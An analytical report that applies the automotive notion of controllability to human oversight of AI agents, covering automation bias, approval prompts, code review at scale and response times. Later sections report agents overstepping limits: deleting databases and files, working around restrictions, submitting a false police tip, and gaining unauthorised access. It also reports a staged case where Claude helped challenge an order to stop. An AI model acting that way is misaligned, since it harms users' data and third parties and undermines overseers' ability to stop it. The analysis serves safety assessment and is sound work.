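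Anecdotal accounts, some of them first-hand, describe drivers compensating for equipment failures. They press much harder on the pedal when the brakes lose power assistance, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, or stop by starlight after the headlights fail. An automated driving system must be able to do the same, or the original safety argument, which relied on the driver, no longer holds.

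Power steering shows how much the rating can change. In an ordinary car, an electric motor helps the driver turn the wheel. Brewer and colleagues rate the sudden loss of this help ASIL B, on the assumption that an attentive driver is there, and the mechanical steering still works. An automated lane-centring system may use the same motor to steer. If the motor then fails and nobody is holding the wheel, the car doesn't steer at all. In their lane-centring analysis, that loss of function is ASIL D. One set of ratings that would produce both levels is:

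| | Attentive driver | No driver ready to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of losing the motor | Steering becomes heavy | Nothing turns the wheels |
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| Level | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| Target for random hardware failures, per billion hours | 100 | 10 |

The motor is as reliable as before, but its permitted failure rate is now a tenth of what it was. The response to a fault may also have to change. With a human driver, it is safe to switch off the assistance gradually and show a warning light. Brewer and colleagues point out that without an engaged driver, this response is safe only if another system can steer, for example by braking the wheels on one side.

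The company that automates a car may never have seen the safety analysis of its parts, and industry guidance does not always fill the gap. ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines*, which covers steering with no mechanical link to the wheels, applies only when a person, not an automated system, is steering.

Koopman and colleagues recommend obtaining or reconstructing every assumption about the driver. If that is impossible, engineers should analyse how each part can fail and check that the automation can respond. They should also assume that any defect reported in similar production cars could occur in theirs, such as brakes that lag or a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel. Koopman and colleagues don't estimate how many parts are affected, but any part whose safety requirements were lowered because a driver was expected to intervene needs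 to be reassessed.

### Treating every failure as uncontrollable

The simplest approach when there is no driver is to rate every hazardous event C3, so that no one can claim credit for a driver's ability to control it. Brewer and colleagues did this for Levels 4 and 5 because some planned vehicles had no steering wheel or pedals and ISO 26262 gave no clear guidance on rating such vehicles.

Assigning C3 rather than C1 also raises costs. Of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure in the ISO 26262 table, leaving out the zero classes, nine need only ordinary quality management at C1, but only three do at C3. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, object that this burdens suppliers whose parts contribute nothing to automated driving. These parts have the same functions and failure modes whether or not the car drives itself, yet their suppliers face stricter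 requirements, higher development costs and fewer chances to reuse a design. A manufacturer can avoid this by classifying the risk differently, but then it no longer conforms to the standard.

Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability that covers cars with and without drivers and keeps the principles of the original. Their complaint about cost is fair, but the same failure can have different consequences in a driverless car. If a windscreen wiper stops in heavy rain, a driver would slow down and pull over. The failure may not matter in a driverless car whose sensors are all on the roof, but in one whose main camera looks through the windscreen, rain may block the camera's view of the road. The old rating and an automatic C3 could each be wrong, so engineers can't choose a rating without analysing the part in its new setting.

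### Modelling shared control

At Levels 2 and 3, a person is still there but does only part of the driving. Monkhouse and colleagues propose a model for finding the hazards this creates. Their model replaces the single driver box in the older MISRA model with three levels of driving task that the person and the machine may share: planning a route, manoeuvring through traffic, and working the steering and pedals. It also compares what is expected to happen with what the person or the machine perceives.

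This helps an analyst look for cases in which the driver and the car interpret the road differently. Monkhouse's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (University of York, 2020) gives examples such as graffiti on a road sign that misleads a camera controlling the car's speed. Nothing has broken, but the driver can read the sign, so the car speeding up surprises the only person who could correct it.

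Analysts can use the model to identify causes of hazards, but it doesn't produce a controllability class, and Monkhouse and colleagues say that analysts still need a method for applying it. The model suits Levels 2 and 3 better than Level 4, where the system does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for.

### Transferability and predictability

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) keeps controllability for Levels 4 and 5 but bases it on what the vehicle can do instead of what a driver can do. Half of the authors work at Torc Robotics, a driverless-lorry company owned by Daimler Truck. The paper divides controllability into two parts.

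Transferability is the vehicle's ability to pass control from its main driving system to a fallback, a technical mechanism that brings the vehicle to a safe state without relying on a person. The fallback must finish before the fault can cause harm, and must not create a new danger, for example by stopping the vehicle just beyond a blind bend. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to their own manoeuvres.

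| Class | Transferability (T) | Predictability (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A full backup takes over without interruption | All measures stay within their limits |
| 1 | The fallback usually works in time, with reduced function | Occasional departures, each with an explanation |
| 2 | The fallback works only in some conditions, and may only be able to stop in the lane | Measures fail in identifiable conditions |
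| 3 | No fallback, or one that often can't finish in time | Measures fail systematically |

Predictability has four measures: how well the vehicle's movement fits what people expect in that setting, how clear its intention is, whether its signals match its movements, and how often it brakes or swerves without a visible reason. The worst of the four determines the class. The vehicle's intention must also be clear early enough for people to respond. If a pedestrian has to decide within four seconds whether to cross and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the intention must be clear within 2.5 seconds.

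To combine the two classes, Shinde and colleagues start with the transferability number, add nothing for P0 or P1, one for P2 and two for P3, and cap the total at 3. A lorry rated T1 and P2 therefore gets C2. They present the formula as an illustration and offer alternatives, including taking the worse of the two classes.

The standard already counts a pedestrian's chance to get out of the way as part of controllability, although the definition Shinde and colleagues quote mentions only the driver. The proposal to use predictability is therefore a smaller departure than it looks. It adds a way to measure whether the vehicle's behaviour gives the pedestrian that chance.

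Their most useful idea is the gap between the designed fallback and the achievable one. Suppose a lorry is designed to pull onto the hard shoulder after a sensor failure, a fallback rated T1. On a bridge with no shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is rated T2. The gap is 2 − 1 = 1, so the company must qualify its claim, gather more evidence or keep the lorry off such bridges. A gap of two or more makes the claim invalid in those conditions unless the company changes the design or the operating domain.

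Engineers can measure a vehicle's response to faults more easily than a driver's reaction, because they can trigger thousands of faults in one vehicle but can surprise each driver only once. As with driver tests, 299 successes without a failure support a 99 per cent success rate. But repeating one fault on one empty road 299 times mostly shows that the software responds consistently in that situation. The tests have to vary the faults and surroundings in the proportions the vehicle will meet.

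Using a fallback to improve the controllability class can also make the argument circular. An event rated S3 and E4 that nobody can control (C3) is ASIL D. A T1 fallback and predictable behaviour would lower it to C1, and therefore to ASIL B. If engineers then developed the fallback to ASIL B, they would be relaxing the requirements for the part that justified the lower level. Shinde and colleagues generally forbid counting a fallback both as controllability and as a safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL. They also say that their proposed classes supplement the standard's rating and do not relax the ASIL. It would be simpler to leave the event at C3, accept ASIL D, and count the fallback only towards meeting it, which would leave their tests and gap measure just as useful.

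They also warn against training a driving system to score well on a predictability measure and then citing the score as evidence. The system may have learned to satisfy the measure without becoming easier for people to predict, so the evidence has to come from an independent monitor. Cars have an advantage over many software agents because stopping usually makes them safer.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs the best-known test of cars that do not rely on a driver for controllability. In Waymo's published analyses, which cover more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. A car with nobody ready to take over can therefore be much safer than a human driver, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. This is a serious objection to any rule that treats human supervision as necessary for safety.

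But an injury-crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures nobody. For example, a driverless car might enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction and try to get around the patrol cars holding back traffic. Almost any human driver would stop, and the car's behaviour would be dangerous if workers were in the road.

Developers therefore need other evidence alongside crash rates. Favaro et al. (2026), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria for deciding whether a driverless system is ready for release. They include predicted collision risk, compliance with the rules of the road, encounters with vulnerable road users, and safety in the field.

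A good crash record can't replace engineering evidence for steering and brakes, because even a very long record is too short to check the rarest failures. Suppose a fleet drove 200 million miles in 10 million hours, an average of 20 miles an hour. At the ASIL D target of 10 random hardware failures per billion hours, the expected number in that time is about 0.1. To support the target with 95 per cent confidence from road experience alone, the fleet would need about 300 million hours without such a failure, 30 times as many as it drove.

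People can still intervene in a driverless service, but they act on the whole fleet and after the event. If a car drove into a closed stretch of freeway, regulators or managers could remove freeways from the operational design domain, which would protect people from the next mistake. They can't intervene in the seconds before a car drives into a construction site, when only the car's own driving system and fallback can stop it.

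## Whether people overseeing AI notice and judge its errors

Many companies that deploy AI keep an overseer, a person expected to notice the system's errors and prevent or stop their effects. If the overseer catches nearly all the errors, the company can argue that the system needs less testing. This argument for controllability credit depends on several claims about the overseer.

### The argument step by step

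1. An overseer is in place while the system works.
2. The overseer notices the error.
3. The overseer judges it correctly, as an error that needs a particular response.
4. The overseer can act in time.
5. The action works.

The conclusion that the system needs less assurance depends on five premises, all of which must hold for an error to be stopped. Suppose an overseer is always in place and each of the other four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently. All four then succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66 per cent of the time, so about one error in three gets through. To stop 90 per cent of errors, each step would have to succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time (the fourth root of 0.9).

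| Success at each step | All four succeed | Class on the car scale |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | C3 |
| 95% | 81% | C3 |
| 97.4% | 90% | C2 |
| 99% | 96% | C2 |
| 99.75% | 99% | C1 |

If the steps are not independent, multiplying their success rates still works as long as each rate is measured only on errors that were handled correctly at every earlier step. If a company instead tests each step separately and finds a 90 per cent success rate at all four, the overall rate could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if each step fails on a different tenth of the errors, to 90 per cent, if all four fail on the same tenth.

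When an overseer's failures at different steps occur together, the overseer stops more errors on average, but the average can hide bad periods. Suppose an overseer succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time when fresh and 81 per cent when tired, and half the errors arrive in each state. The success rate at each step averages 90 per cent, and the overseer stops 70 per cent of errors overall, but only 43 per cent of those that arrive when the overseer is tired.

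Speed and the ability to undo an action largely determine the last two steps. Noticing and judging come first, so if an overseer notices and correctly judges only half of all errors, a stop button can help with at most that half.

### Automation bias

People tend to rely on automated outputs instead of looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting a false cancer warning, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it.

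Over-reliance on automation predates modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in aviation research published in 1999, Skitka and colleagues found that people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found the same among radiologists reading mammograms, including very experienced ones.

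A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI. This is a problem for oversight because companies often introduce AI to outperform the experts they then ask to supervise it, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out.

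*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, recommends a measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, because it separates that bias from other causes of error. Researchers record a person's own judgement, show the person the AI's output, and count how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgement. Controllability credit depends instead on the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong diagnoses, and a pathologist working alone would have judged 80 of those cases correctly. If the AI's output overturns eight of the 80, the rate of automation bias is 10 per cent, but the pathologist corrects only 72 of the 100 errors.

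*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an initial identification, saw advice, and could then change their answer. Automation bias was measured at 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. Those rates are fairly low, but participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which many overseers never do. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice.

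The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they held more favourable views of AI. An interface that accepts an output with one click but requires a written reason to reject it therefore discourages people from rejecting errors.

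People's reliance on automated advice in public decisions can also change over time. Stevenson found in 2018 that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Measurements from the first months of a deployment may therefore not describe how people use the system later. Judges who drifted back were not necessarily catching the tool's errors, because they may also have ignored it when it was right.

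### Loss of vigilance and skill

An overseer who starts out careful may become less so. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for some time, overseers may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

As with drivers, overseers can therefore become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable. Someone who checks 100 outputs a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will come across an error about every ten working days. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, that interval grows to about 100 working days, and the overseer has less practice at catching errors and less reason to look closely. The improvement is still worth having, but a company that measured how well its overseers caught errors in the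 old version can't assume that they will catch the same share in the new one.

People who oversee AI can also lose the skills they need to judge its work. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals need to maintain pathologists' expertise even if AI can handle the growing volume of work, because nobody can oversee a diagnosis without being able to make one. People may not notice that they are losing this ability. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent help from a language model made people feel they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one employee of the AI company Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. That may be efficient, but engineers who no longer write code may become worse at spotting what is wrong with it.

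### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve each command before running it. This directly tests whether users notice and judge errors, because they see the command and can take as long as they like to read it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

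Catching 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands falls well within C3, the least controllable class on the car scale. It reduces the number of dangerous commands that get through by a factor of 1.16, while process engineers usually assume a factor of ten for an operator answering an alarm.

The experiment also shows that human overseers can miss the same errors as another safeguard. Anthropic tested an automated classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers had rejected only six of those 116, or about 5 per cent. If the two checks had failed independently, one would expect the testers to have rejected about 16.

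Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with the classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, that extra care would have to make a very large difference to raise the figure from 13.6 per cent to 90.

Data from ordinary use are consistent with inattention but don't prove it. Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. Comparing these prompts with plans in the same product is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some rejections reflect a change of mind or taste, but people evidently do read plans. Plans also arrive less often than commands and describe something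 the user cares about.

Many users remove the permission prompts, so the first premise, that an overseer is in place, can also fail. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is more convincing when people are reviewing a plan or a finished change than when they have already answered dozens of prompts that day.

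### How supervision changes with experience

Users who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

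Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters instead of approving every action. That is a sensible account of how skilled people supervise, but the data measure how often users interrupt, not what share of errors they catch. Users who don't approve each action also have more opportunity to interrupt. Only 32 per cent of sampled interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they step in to supply context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns. That could be most of the turns with a serious error or very few of them, depending on how often Claude makes one.

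The study also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Humans had some form of involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Human involvement was therefore less common where errors are probably harder to recognise. Overall, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person in the loop and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any later human review in a customer's systems.

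Long turns are also a problem for users who intend to step in. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen attentively for that long, so they may judge only the result.

### Who reviews the code

Programmers usually submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges them. Reviewers have time to think, but AI has increased the number of changes they have to judge.

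*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in fairly popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16 per cent. The low rates partly reflect the projects in which agents work, since the difference in review between AI-written and human-written pull requests is much smaller in projects that have both.

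| Same projects | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed it | 6% | 17% |
| Comments by people per pull request, excluding commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People looked at AI-written changes about as often as at human-written ones, but said about 40 per cent less about each. The comments in the last row include even brief ones such as "done" and "thanks". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source projects for AI research also left fewer comments per thousand lines as AI use rose. In these projects, AI-written changes were also less likely to get a human review, typically by 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results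 by contributor.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review at a mid-sized software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which the company approached in the tenth month. Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

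The rates at which engineers reversed merged changes or fixed them afterwards stayed flat. This is the best evidence in the study that lighter review did little damage, perhaps because the AI's code was good or the automated reviewers were effective. But the number of changes doubled, so a flat rate still means that about twice as many faulty changes reached the product, and the measure misses faults nobody has found yet. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the number of comments is only a rough guide to attention.

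### What review can mean at 45 times the volume

That company roughly doubled its output, but Anthropic's has grown far more. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic reported in its stock-market listing prospectus, as amended in November 2026, that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. It also reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September. The Decoder had reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter. The two figures may not count exactly the same code, but either increase is too large for the old kind of review.

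Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading a colleague's code. At 45 times the volume, the same reading would take 45 hours a day. To keep it to an hour, the engineer would have to spend 80 seconds on what used to take an hour, or read only one change in 45. The thinking required would grow less than the volume of code, since much of the code may be routine or easy to test. But even if only a tenth of the extra code needed careful reading, the engineer would spend more than five hours a day on it all.

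Reading a random sample of changes still provides evidence about how the system usually behaves, which can support assurance. By the formula for driver tests, if one change in 100 contains a certain kind of flaw, an engineer who reads 299 random changes and can recognise the flaw has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But if engineers review one change in 45, any particular dangerous change has only a 2 per cent chance of being read before it takes effect, so sampling justifies almost no controllability credit for a single bad change.

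*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses the example of Knight Capital to show that severe harm can follow from one change accepted under ordinary oversight. The American trading firm put faulty code into use on 1 August 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. No AI was involved. The reviewers rate the controllability of DeepMind's system as uncertain.

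A company can instead use software to select the changes that people should read. The overseer then sees only those changes, so if the software selects 90 per cent of dangerous changes and the overseer recognises 90 per cent of those, together they catch 81 per cent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any. It also cites Monperrus, who argues that inspection by agents will replace human code review. If that happens, a company will lose one of the ways its engineers learn how their own software works.

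People can still review designs, permissions, test results and changes to the most critical parts of a system, which is closer to approving a plan than to approving a command. According to Europa Press, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. There is now too much code for that supervision to consist mainly of reading it.

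### Where people do catch errors

Human overseers can still be useful. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that reviewers had to send the agent feedback or change the code directly in 15.4 per cent of the merged agent-written changes it examined. Reviewers were improving a fair share of the work, although the figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

People judge AI output better when checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. A clerk can quickly compare the amount on an invoice with the amount an agent proposes to pay. A doctor who has to repeat the whole diagnosis to check it gains little from a fluent explanation, which may also make a wrong answer more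 persuasive.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it takes time and, as Sterz and colleagues note, makes the system less popular with its users. Because people then do much of the work the AI was supposed to save them, a company will probably reserve this approach for its most important decisions. Training can help too, especially if it shows people the system's actual errors, though studies have found inconsistent benefits.

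Another design has the system produce a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The method directs human effort to uncertain cases, but it doesn't catch the error when the set contains a single wrong answer.

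Much of the difficulty in code review comes from missing information. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when AI-written code arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or a person who takes responsibility for it. A company can require all three before review starts, and can require that the evidence of testing come from a source other than the agent.

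### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues bring these factors together in four conditions. An overseer is effective only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or the effects it has;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires them to stay attentive; and
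- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

Noticing and judging errors require epistemic access and self-control, while the last two steps of the argument for credit depend mostly on causal power. That argument omits fitting intentions and assumes that an overseer who recognises an error will want to stop it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, management measured progress by merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held up a doubtful change also slowed progress toward the company's target. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has to prevent unfair decisions by a hiring system while inviting only the candidates who appear strongest.

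Overseers who know they will have to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let an error pass because agreeing is easier to defend. A company could avoid this by asking overseers for their reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the system.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. The classes for drivers offer one answer, because they define enough as a success rate, which a company can measure. The company can plant realistic errors in the overseers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many they stop. By the formula for driver tests, 29 successes in a row would support a rate of 90 per cent. If the 1,053 testers are typical, a group of overseers approving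 individual commands would probably fail to stop the first planted error.

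## Whether overseers can stop AI in time, and what can stand in for them

An overseer who recognises a dangerous action still has to intervene before it does lasting harm, and the intervention has to work. These are the last two premises of the argument for controllability credit. A driver may have only a second to brake, and engineers can count how many drivers succeed. People who oversee AI agents may have seconds or months to respond, and the response they choose may fail or make things worse.

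### Time available and time needed

The time available runs from the first sign that someone could see to the moment after which nobody can undo the harm. The time needed is how long people take to detect the sign, decide what it means and carry out a response that takes effect. If the response itself works, controllability is a probability:

controllability = probability that (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) is less than the time available

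On the car scale, it has to be at least 0.9 for C2 and 0.99 for C1.

Average times are a poor guide to this probability, as they are for drivers taking over a car. Suppose an agent publishes a price list with a misplaced decimal point, and a large customer's software will start ordering from it after 20 minutes. The engineer on duty normally needs 12 minutes to see the alert, work out what is wrong and withdraw the list. One alert in five arrives during a meeting, which adds 30 minutes. The average time is 18 minutes, which is within the limit, but the engineer is too late one time in five, so the event is C3.

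Some harm builds up with no single moment at which it becomes irreversible. The time needed then determines how much harm occurs.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 was of this kind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened that morning. Over the previous few days, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Once triggered, the old code kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

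| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems start sending staff automated emails that name the fault. Staff receive 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server floods it with orders. Senior staff see a large position building up in one account. |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Engineers look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers where it works, which sets off the same fault there. |
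| About 10:15 | The orders stop. Knight has made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. |

Knight had 89 minutes before the market opened and only one server to correct, but it had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the eventual loss of more than $460 million averaged about $10 million a minute. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, did not display each account's limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

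Forty-five minutes would satisfy Bridges's minimum times for crediting a process operator, but Knight's engineers had no practised response because the firm had no procedures for such an incident. They removed the newest code, which was a reasonable guess but made the problem worse. A company that relies on its staff to undo a faulty change should use drills to confirm that undoing it helps.

### Agents that delete data in seconds

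Agents can do serious damage much faster than Knight's servers did. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, deleted the main database of a start-up called PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was working on a routine task when it found an access key in the code, used the key to reach the database, and deleted the backups too. Someone reading the agent's log as it worked might have had slightly more than nine seconds to stop it, counting from when it found the key, but would have had to understand immediately what the key gave access to.

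In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the account as an allegation. Deleting that many files in 103 seconds at a steady pace would mean about 470 a second, so a developer who took ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost nearly 5,000 files. The agent's apology, also reported in Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), came after the deletion.

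Neither case comes close to the ten minutes that Bridges's rules require before an operator in a control room gets any credit. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count doesn't include agents that ran without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate a rate, but it does suggest that PocketOS was not an isolated event.

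### A false police tip

Harm can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions Claude had taken on real websites, some run by federal, state and local government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

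Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up sighting through the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

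Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

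Overseers would have had until a detective acted on the tip, perhaps the next morning, to step in. No detective acted on it, because it had been marked as spam in the police website's records. This was luck and not the work of any overseer at Anthropic.

An incident from January 2026 took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case, which came to light only after staff identified further transcripts in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million and Claude to review those. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to get through them. Such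 searches can help a company correct its training and test environments, but they come too late to stop the original action.

### Systems that affect their own controllability

ISO 26262 rates controllability for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, and treats it as fixed for that combination. A faulty wheel motor does not start turning the car in some other way when the driver steers against it, so engineers could trigger similar faults repeatedly and measure how drivers respond. The 737 MAX's MCAS pushed the nose down again after pilots countered it, but it followed a fixed rule that Boeing could have reproduced in a simulator.

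An agent that works around restrictions has no such fixed pattern. Suppose 90 per cent of its harmful actions are slips, such as deleting the wrong folder, and a stop instruction halts it in 99 per cent of those cases. In the other 10 per cent, the agent is working around an obstacle to finish its task, and the instruction halts it only half the time. Overall, the instruction works about 94 per cent of the time, which is C2. If the company tests only slips, it will claim C1. If a new version of the model raises the share of workarounds from 10 to 30 per cent, the success rate falls to 84 per cent and the class to C3, even though the overseer, the task and the stop instruction have not changed.

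A controllability rating for an agent therefore holds only for the version and the kinds of failure that the company tested. A failure and the loss of control can also have the same cause. Whatever leads an agent to disregard a restriction may also lead it to disregard an instruction to stop, so an engineer can't multiply the probability of failure by the probability of losing control as though they were independent.

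The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a simulation in which Claude found that a new model appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected its concerns and told it to stop. Claude then helped an employee challenge the decision. The scenario was staged, and some people may sympathise with Claude's aim, but it shows that a stop instruction in a conversation is an input that the model may or may not follow. A switch that cuts off the model's access works whether or not the model complies.

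### Permissions, limits, delays and stops

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. It defines a deployment control as something separate from the model's judgement that restricts the system's actions, contains their effects, or helps people discover and stop harm sooner. Such controls can make up for slow overseers, though some still need a person to complete the response.

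Narrow permissions help most in cases like PocketOS. If the key had allowed the agent only to read the database, nobody would have needed to react in nine seconds. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and draws a lesson about unlimited access rights. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped months of work. After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. Withholding access reduces exposure, so an assessor should count it under exposure and not again under controllability.

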